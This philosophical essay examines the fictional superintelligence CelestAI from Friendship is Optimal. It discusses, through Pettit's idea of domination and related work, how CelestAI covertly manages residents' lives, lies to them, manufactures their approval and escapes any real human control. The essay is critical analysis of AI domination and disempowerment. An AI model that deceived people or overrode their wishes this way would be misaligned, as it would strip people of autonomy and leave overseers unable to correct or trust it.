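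Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone matching pieces of the same illusion, and found it less objectionable but still objectionable. Equestria is better than that because its inhabitants know where they are, though they may be badly mistaken about other things, such as what CelestAI is doing to the rest of the universe.

Another difference is that Butterscotch loves David, while the deceived father's children secretly detest him. However, CelestAI gave her a mind that would love David. A man who feared that his wife was only pretending to love him would be relieved to learn that she meant it, but perhaps less relieved if he then learned that somebody had built her for him.

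Nozick also imagined improved machines. One would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, roughly as CelestAI did for Lars, and another would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us." This worry applies to Equestria too, because CelestAI can arrange nearly everything that happens to a pony.

### Better off than what?

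The obvious way to judge whether uploaded people are better off is to compare their lives with life before CelestAI. Many emigrants clearly gained by that standard, because David was lonely and the terminally ill had months to live. But the residents of the imaginary town of 100 who left because it was getting worse were better off only compared with staying there after others had gone.

Weijers has some evidence about how much that comparison matters. In one version of his experiment, 42% of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to enter a machine that simulated enhanced versions of their favourite people. In another version, which 101 people read, their family and friends had all gone into separate machines and would never contact them again, and 68% would enter. The machine was no better in the second version and the person inside would be just as alone, but the machine had become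 more attractive because reality had got worse.

As with coercion, a defender of CelestAI can't use the emptied world as the baseline without asking who emptied it. That baseline may be right for judging a single upload late in the story, when CelestAI can no longer bring anyone's neighbours back. But anyone judging everything CelestAI did has to include the emptying.

Weijers also describes a scenario he didn't test, in which every other human is gone. You can stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old friends, and you will be equally happy either way. He expects people to choose the simulated friends. In the story, the last man on Earth had roughly this choice, except that the uploaded people were real, and he stayed where he was.

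The old world might not have lasted, though. The rival AI that planned the smile disease had seen a lot of smiling people and, as *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* puts it, drawn the "dumbest, most limited inference" about what humans want. The Eldraeverse poster thinks that, with programmers building AIs like that, most of humanity was "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" to end up with CelestAI. If everyone would otherwise have died, even a mediocre life in Equestria is a large improvement.

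CelestAI stopped the rival AI and uploaded people in separate steps. A firefighter who saves a family from a burning house has done them an enormous favour. But if she moves them to her own estate after the fire is out, she can't defend the move by saying that they would otherwise have burned. CelestAI could have removed the threat and left people at home, so the uploads need their own justification.

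The most demanding comparison is with an AI built to give people what they want without the ponies. CelestAI would never have chosen to leave the ponies out, so the complaint that something much better was possible is mainly about Hanna. Its strength depends on what she could realistically have built. Hanna believed that most of the alternatives were fatal, and in the story she seems to be right. In his 2023 post, Iceman is more hopeful about real systems, because he thinks GPT-4 gives a pretty good account of what people want if asked neutrally. Describing what people want is a long way from giving it to them, but if Hanna could have got that far, the ponies would be harder to excuse.

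### The wish not to be managed

CelestAI can give David company and Lars drink with little difficulty, but it is far harder to satisfy someone who wants to run her own life without anyone arranging it for her.

Agnes, a hypothetical boatbuilder with failing eyesight, wants to succeed or fail by her own work. She emigrates after long thought and starts building. Her first boat leaks, she works out why, and the second one floats. But CelestAI chose the timber, placed the leak where she would learn from it, and sent a pony to admire the second boat just as she was losing heart. Agnes has the best month of her life, unaware that CelestAI has frustrated the wish she cares most about.

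Agnes wanted to be unmanaged, not just to feel unmanaged, so her delight in the boat does nothing to satisfy that wish. Her ignorance is part of the problem, since she might have objected if she had known.

She can't easily find out, either. If she asks, CelestAI may give her any answer it likes, because its honesty rule covers only Hofvarpnir's employees. If she tests the timber, CelestAI can arrange the result. A visitor who compared her with a boatbuilder whom CelestAI had left alone would find both ponies cheerful and both boats sound. So asking ponies how satisfied they are can't reveal whether CelestAI is satisfying them in the sense its goal requires.

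CelestAI might knowingly frustrate this wish. Suppose that satisfying all of Agnes's values would score 100, with 30 for the wish not to be managed and 70 for everything else. If CelestAI manages her life perfectly, it scores 70. If it leaves her alone, she gets the 30, but bad luck and poor timber halve the rest to 35. The total is only 65, so CelestAI manages her.

If the wish is worth *w*, managing her scores 100 − *w* and leaving her alone scores *w* + (100 − *w*)/2, so leaving her alone is better only if *w* is more than about 33. On these figures, CelestAI would respect the wishes of people who value their independence above that threshold and secretly override those of everyone who values it even slightly less.

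At 70 points, Agnes may still be better off than she was on Earth, so Equestria may still satisfy her values better overall. But that claim is less impressive than it sounded, because the total can rise while CelestAI permanently denies her something she had before she arrived. And if Agnes thinks of her independence as her own decision, it was a mistake to assign it points and weigh it against good timber.

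CelestAI could satisfy most of what Agnes wants by standing back. It could fix the rules for how wood and water behave, tell her what they are, and then leave her to it. A father who lets his daughter cook dinner and steps in only if there is a fire isn't managing her cooking. Agnes might still object that CelestAI stands back only as long as it calculates that it should. But that is a worry about domination, and it would remain even if CelestAI never interfered with her boats again.

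### What each theory leaves of the argument

The theories of welfare disagree about Agnes's secretly assisted boat, and about the life Lars leads once CelestAI has altered him to enjoy it.

| Theory | CelestAI's secret help to Agnes | Lars's life after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good for her | Very good |
| Desire theory | Bad for her in one important way | Good by his new desires, poor by his old ones |
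| Objective list | Makes her achievement smaller | Pleasant but rather empty |

CelestAI's defenders can make their best case from hedonism. A hedonist would replace the premise about values with one about pleasure, and Equestria is extremely pleasant. The help Agnes never notices only adds to her enjoyment, and for a hedonist, contact with reality matters only if it makes people happier. But hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, so it leaves open what anyone owes them. A hedonist can believe that a comforting lie made a dying man's last week better and still think his family wronged him by telling it.

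On a desire theory, most emigrants are probably better off too, with exceptions like the people who wanted their town back. Cases in which CelestAI changed what people want are harder to judge. Whether Lars is better off, for example, depends on how much weight the theory gives his old desires.

Objective-list theories can support either side. Emigrants get long lives, good health and close friends, which most lists include. But they know less about the universe than they think, and CelestAI may be helping with whatever they achieve. A critic who prefers this kind of theory can say that Lars is wasting his life even though he loves it. Uncomfortably like CelestAI, the critic would then be deciding what is good for Lars without giving his own opinion much weight.

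If uploading is survival, the theories come closest to agreeing about people who are dying. A woman who would have died by spring gets centuries of pleasure, most of what she wanted and plenty of friends. But if CelestAI lied to get her to upload, it wronged her even though it saved her life, like the man who repaired the gas leak.

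## What a comfortable life without power lacks

Suppose CelestAI had obtained every agreement honestly and left inhabited planets alone. A woman named Vera studies its design for ten unhurried years before she emigrates. She is sober, she has talked to people who think uploading is death, and CelestAI has answered all her questions truthfully. Any remaining objection must be to Vera's life in Equestria.

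Critics could object that she can't go back, has no say over the rules, and lives in a shard instead of a world she shares with everyone else. They could also object that CelestAI makes friends to suit her and lets her develop only in ways it finds satisfying. Her agreement is a much better answer to some of these objections than to others.

### No way back

Uploading destroys the body, and TV Tropes mentions nobody who returns to human life. This may be partly CelestAI's choice. In Defoloce's story, CelestAI operates a robot pony outside Equestria, so it could perhaps give Vera a robot body too, at least while Earth still exists.

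In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should generally leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, but that if a man sells himself into slavery, the sale should be void. Mill reasoned that we respect the man's choices because he should be free, and that this can't be a reason to respect a choice that would end his freedom for good. He also doubted that any lesser commitments, except those about money, should be wholly irrevocable.

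Mill's argument should not rule out every irreversible choice. A woman who donates a kidney can't get it back, but she still decides what to do with the rest of her life, whereas someone who sells himself into slavery gives that authority to another person. Emigration involves both kinds of loss. Giving up hands for hooves is like donating a kidney, and Vera can surely agree to it after ten years' thought. Giving CelestAI permanent power over her surroundings is more like selling herself into slavery.

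Unlike a slave, Vera does as she pleases all day, and CelestAI works for her satisfaction. This probably makes her agreement valid at the start, but the agreement has to last a very long time. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any century that she will come to want to leave. Over fifty years the chance is only about 0.5%. Over ten thousand years, which is not long in Equestria, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If she wants to leave after nine thousand years, the agreement she made as a human is a poor reason to refuse her.

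If hardly anyone ever wanted to leave, CelestAI would give up very little by granting a standing right to do so. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, machines far cleverer than people run a comfortable society that its members may leave. But CelestAI would have to keep somewhere for people who left to go, and by the end of Iceman's story it has turned the Earth into computing material.

### No say over the rules

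CelestAI makes the rules of Equestria without a vote, though sometimes considerately. It makes ponies vegetarian, for example, but grows plants that taste of meat for those who miss it. It needs residents' agreement to alter their minds, but it can change nearly everything around them without asking.

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who helped revive the republican idea of freedom, calls this kind of power domination. On his 1997 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. It need not ever interfere. A horse whose rider lets it go where it likes still isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on republicanism applies the idea to the American colonists, who would have remained subject to Britain's power to take their last penny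 even under a kindly master.

CelestAI can interfere with Vera. Whether it would do so arbitrarily depends on what "arbitrary" means, and Pettit has explained the word in two ways. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. In later work he asks whether those people control the interference. The two tests usually give the same result for human rulers, because the risk of losing office makes many of them attend to other people's interests. They give different results for CelestAI, because its goal forces it to track Vera's values but she has no control over it.

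Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would still dominate people, who would be like the pets of a kind owner. He thinks this would be true even if the AI were certain never to want to harm anyone, because it could still do so if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with hardwired desires would count as an agent.

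Luck (2024) answers in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning applies to God. A perfectly good God can't want to do evil, but people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. Nobody can overthrow God either. So it seems that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist.

Asking what happens when Vera objects is a better test than asking what the ruler is able to want, as both writers do. CelestAI can't change its goal, so Vera needn't worry that it will turn cruel on a whim, but this gives her no control over it. If she tells it to stop arranging her successes, it will stop only if stopping would satisfy her values better overall. It weighs her objection with everything else and may override it, as it overrode Agnes's wish to build her boats unaided. By Pettit's later test, CelestAI dominates Vera even though it can't choose to act differently. By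 his earlier test, it dominates her at least when its measure of her values differs from her own judgement of her interests.

The comparison with God is also too generous to CelestAI. The God in Luck's argument is perfectly good, whereas Hanna wrote CelestAI's goal and got part of it wrong. Sparrow warns that fixing an AI's motives makes its idea of people's interests more likely to drift away from theirs. In the story, ponies who would have objected to the destruction of the aliens had no way to stop it. So even someone who doesn't mind living under a superior would have reason to want a say over the rules.

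Pettit's standard can look impossibly strict. In any town, enough neighbours acting together could overpower one woman, so her freedom always depends a little on their goodwill. This is less of a problem if domination comes in degrees, and Pettit accepts in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that any degree of it reduces a person's freedom somewhat. The neighbours would have to organise, and one of them might refuse or call the police, whereas CelestAI can interfere with Vera without anyone's cooperation.

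Pettit was answering Niko Kolodny, who doubts that this kind of freedom deserves the role republicans give it. Kolodny thinks people mainly object to being someone's inferior. Pettit's "eyeball test", which is relevant to both views, asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans facing a superintelligence to fail it. But the test assumes that people have an accurate sense of where they stand, and CelestAI can make Vera feel like its equal if she would enjoy that.

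CelestAI could also let the ponies elect a parliament with power to overrule it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why this might achieve little. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone partly because legislators are capable enough to monitor what a bank is doing and can change its mandate, as they occasionally do. A formal power to overrule is not enough if nobody can use it in practice, and a parliament of ponies would depend on CelestAI for nearly everything it knew about CelestAI.

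Vera may still hand over decisions, as people do to doctors and pension funds, provided she can take back control of them. But she can't hand over anyone else's share of that control. If she has a daughter in Equestria, the girl hasn't agreed to anything, despite her mother's ten years of study.

### Separate shards

CelestAI tailors each shard to its residents, but shards can connect. According to TV Tropes, David's shard sometimes connects to a coffee shop run by his friend James, now a pony called Dark Roast, so people can evidently keep some old friends. CelestAI can also run shards at different speeds. If David's ran ten times as fast as James's, James's weekly visits would be ten weeks apart for David.

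In a shared world, people live among neighbours whom nobody chose for them. A neighbour who is learning the trumpet may be annoying, but he could also tell Vera things that nobody arranged for her to hear. If she suspects that CelestAI is managing her life, the obvious step is to compare notes with someone in a different position. But in her shard, CelestAI placed nearly everyone she could ask.

A hermit can give up a common world, and the town he leaves carries on without him. But if everyone leaves, no town remains for anyone who changes her mind. CelestAI could avoid this by keeping one large shard open to all and not choosing who lives in it. Vera's agreement to live in a private shard would then be much easier to accept, because it wouldn't have to be permanent.

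### Companions made to fit

*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the ways AI could go badly, describes the ponies CelestAI creates as full people, comparable in moral worth to the humans, who exist only to be the perfect cast for someone else's life. The essay suggests that CelestAI makes them partly because people would resent spending all day with something better than them at everything.

People can disagree about whether such a pony can be a friend. A sceptic would say that a real friend must have been able to prefer someone else, and CelestAI gave Butterscotch a mind suited to David. It also arranged how they met. In the game, David defended her from a pony who was bullying her, but CelestAI was controlling both ponies. When it later gave her a full mind, it kept most of her history but changed some of it, including the constant bullying, so she may not remember the start of their friendship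 as he does.

A defender can answer that nobody chooses what they find lovable. Evolution disposed parents to love their babies, and hardly anyone thinks less of a parent's love because of it. CelestAI defends its own friendliness in a similar way when pressed, saying that its friendship is no less real for having a purpose.

The defender seems right that a friendship's origin needn't spoil it, and what happens afterwards matters more. Suppose David becomes cruel. If Butterscotch can argue with him and even leave, he learns something from her decision to stay, and over the years they come to have a shared history. If CelestAI built her to adore him whatever he did, she is more like a convincing audience than a friend. It is unclear from Iceman's plot which she is.

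Made ponies may also have complaints. The Eldraeverse poster objects that CelestAI doesn't first check whether the values these ponies serve are sane or ethical. A man who enjoys humiliating others could have a village of ponies who gladly put up with it. CelestAI's equal regard for made ponies gives them limited protection, because CelestAI also decides what they value.

David can therefore accept the friends CelestAI created for him, as people accept arranged introductions, but he can't accept the arrangement on Butterscotch's behalf. Now that she exists, the most CelestAI could do for her is make sure she can leave him.

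### Growth that CelestAI approves

People in Equestria can develop in many ways. David has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values doing so, and CelestAI can increase people's intelligence or memory if that would satisfy their values. It also awards points called bits, which are useful only for bragging. David compares two of his awards and wonders whether an insight really made him four times happier than particularly good sex.

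Vera can't count on any growth that CelestAI doesn't expect to satisfy her. If she asks to become clever enough to check its work, it might agree if it thinks the knowledge would please her, but if it thinks she would be miserable about what she found, it might distract her with an absorbing geometry problem instead. Equestria eventually becomes too large for an unmodified mind to comprehend, so CelestAI also decides who can understand the place they live in when it decides whom to enhance.

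Of the five losses, this is probably the easiest to accept. Many adults never learn another language, and nobody thinks they need a stronger form of consent for that. But Vera has a special reason to keep some capacity for growth, because she needs it to notice if anything else has gone wrong.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses a related problem, which is what people would do in a "solved world" where technology could do everything better than they could. Even hobbies might lose part of their point, since nobody would need to exercise if a pill could keep them fit. Bostrom thinks much of value could remain, including pleasure, activities people do for their own sake, and purposes they set themselves or give each other. Equestria has most of these. But people could have full control of a solved world and still find that nothing needed doing, so lacking a purpose and lacking power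 are different problems. *Varieties of Doom* connects them by suggesting that people in a world like CelestAI's would invent ever more elaborate games, largely to distract themselves from having no "independent destiny outside of its care".

### Reasons to accept it anyway

Some readers would still choose Equestria. One says that much of what is valuable in the world seems to survive there, and that they would give up comparatively few of the things they care about. This reader would choose it over the present world but doesn't claim it is the best possible one. Another could live with CelestAI and doubts that the most likely outcome of building advanced AI is as good.

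This is a reasonable position. Most people in history lived under rulers they could neither remove nor escape, and they didn't have perfect health either. Even a citizen of a large democracy has almost no individual influence over her government, so Equestria might take very little power from her. But voters acting together can remove a government, while no number of ponies can remove CelestAI.

Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because planes normally arrive safely, but they wouldn't board if the best they could hope for was to survive a hijacking. If domination by a friendly AI is bad enough, we can decide against building one without working out the odds of something worse. Sparrow thinks it is that bad, and that a real risk of superintelligence is a strong reason to halt the research. But Hanna expected others to build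 something deadly if she did nothing, and a person in her position could reasonably prefer domination by a friendly AI.

CelestAI's world could be better than ours, or much better than extinction, and CelestAI could still wrong people through the conditions it attaches, like the doctor who would cure a patient only if he moved onto her estate for good. Comparing Equestria with extinction isn't enough to settle whether it does, because that also depends on what else CelestAI could have done and what it owed them. It seems easily able to provide a way out of Equestria. If it really couldn't, the complaint against it would be much weaker.

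### Losing control without a CelestAI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, people have less leverage. Those who still have leverage may find it hard to use, because a firm or country that keeps humans in charge could fall behind one that doesn't.

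As in the emptying town, each step in this process can be sensible for the person who takes it. A shop owner who replaces her bookkeeper with software may validly consent to that purchase, but nobody has asked her, or anyone else, whether humans should stop running the economy.

Equestria has one large advantage over this future, which is that CelestAI's goal commits it to looking after people even when it no longer needs their help. In the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, there is less reason to keep people comfortable once the economy can run without them. *Varieties of Doom* also expresses doubt that humans with nothing useful to contribute would be allowed to keep a disproportionate share of capital. The comfortable version of disempowerment may therefore be harder to reach and sustain than CelestAI's example suggests.

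It is also less clear who would dominate whom. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power through algorithms and the corporations behind them. If power lies with a few companies, people can try to regulate or replace them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a harder case, in which the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. Changing the institution or its officials would then not solve the main problem.

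### What approval is worth

CelestAI would presumably win a referendum in Equestria by a huge margin. Approval is normally some evidence that a government is legitimate, meaning it has the right to rule, because people can usually tell to some extent whether it treats them acceptably.

Suppose Vera at first thinks CelestAI's rule is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. If an acceptable ruler would win a majority 80% of the time and an unacceptable one 20% of the time, a victory should make her 80% confident that its rule is acceptable. But CelestAI is so good at producing approval that it might win 99% of the time if its rule were acceptable and 98% of the time if it weren't. Its victory would then raise her confidence to only slightly more than 50%. A defeat would be more informative, and should lower her confidence to about 33%.

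Valid consent on arrival doesn't solve this problem. Vera may have known exactly what she was accepting, but her opinion a thousand years later comes from a mind that has spent those years in surroundings CelestAI designed.

Human governments also influence what people think of them, through schools, news and sometimes lies, but they rarely control all the alternatives. An opposition party may publish an embarrassing report, or a cousin abroad may mention that her rent is lower. People's approval is better evidence when they have heard such things and could act on them. The clearest test for CelestAI would be to offer people a decent life outside Equestria, let those who had tried both talk freely to those who hadn't, and see how many came back.
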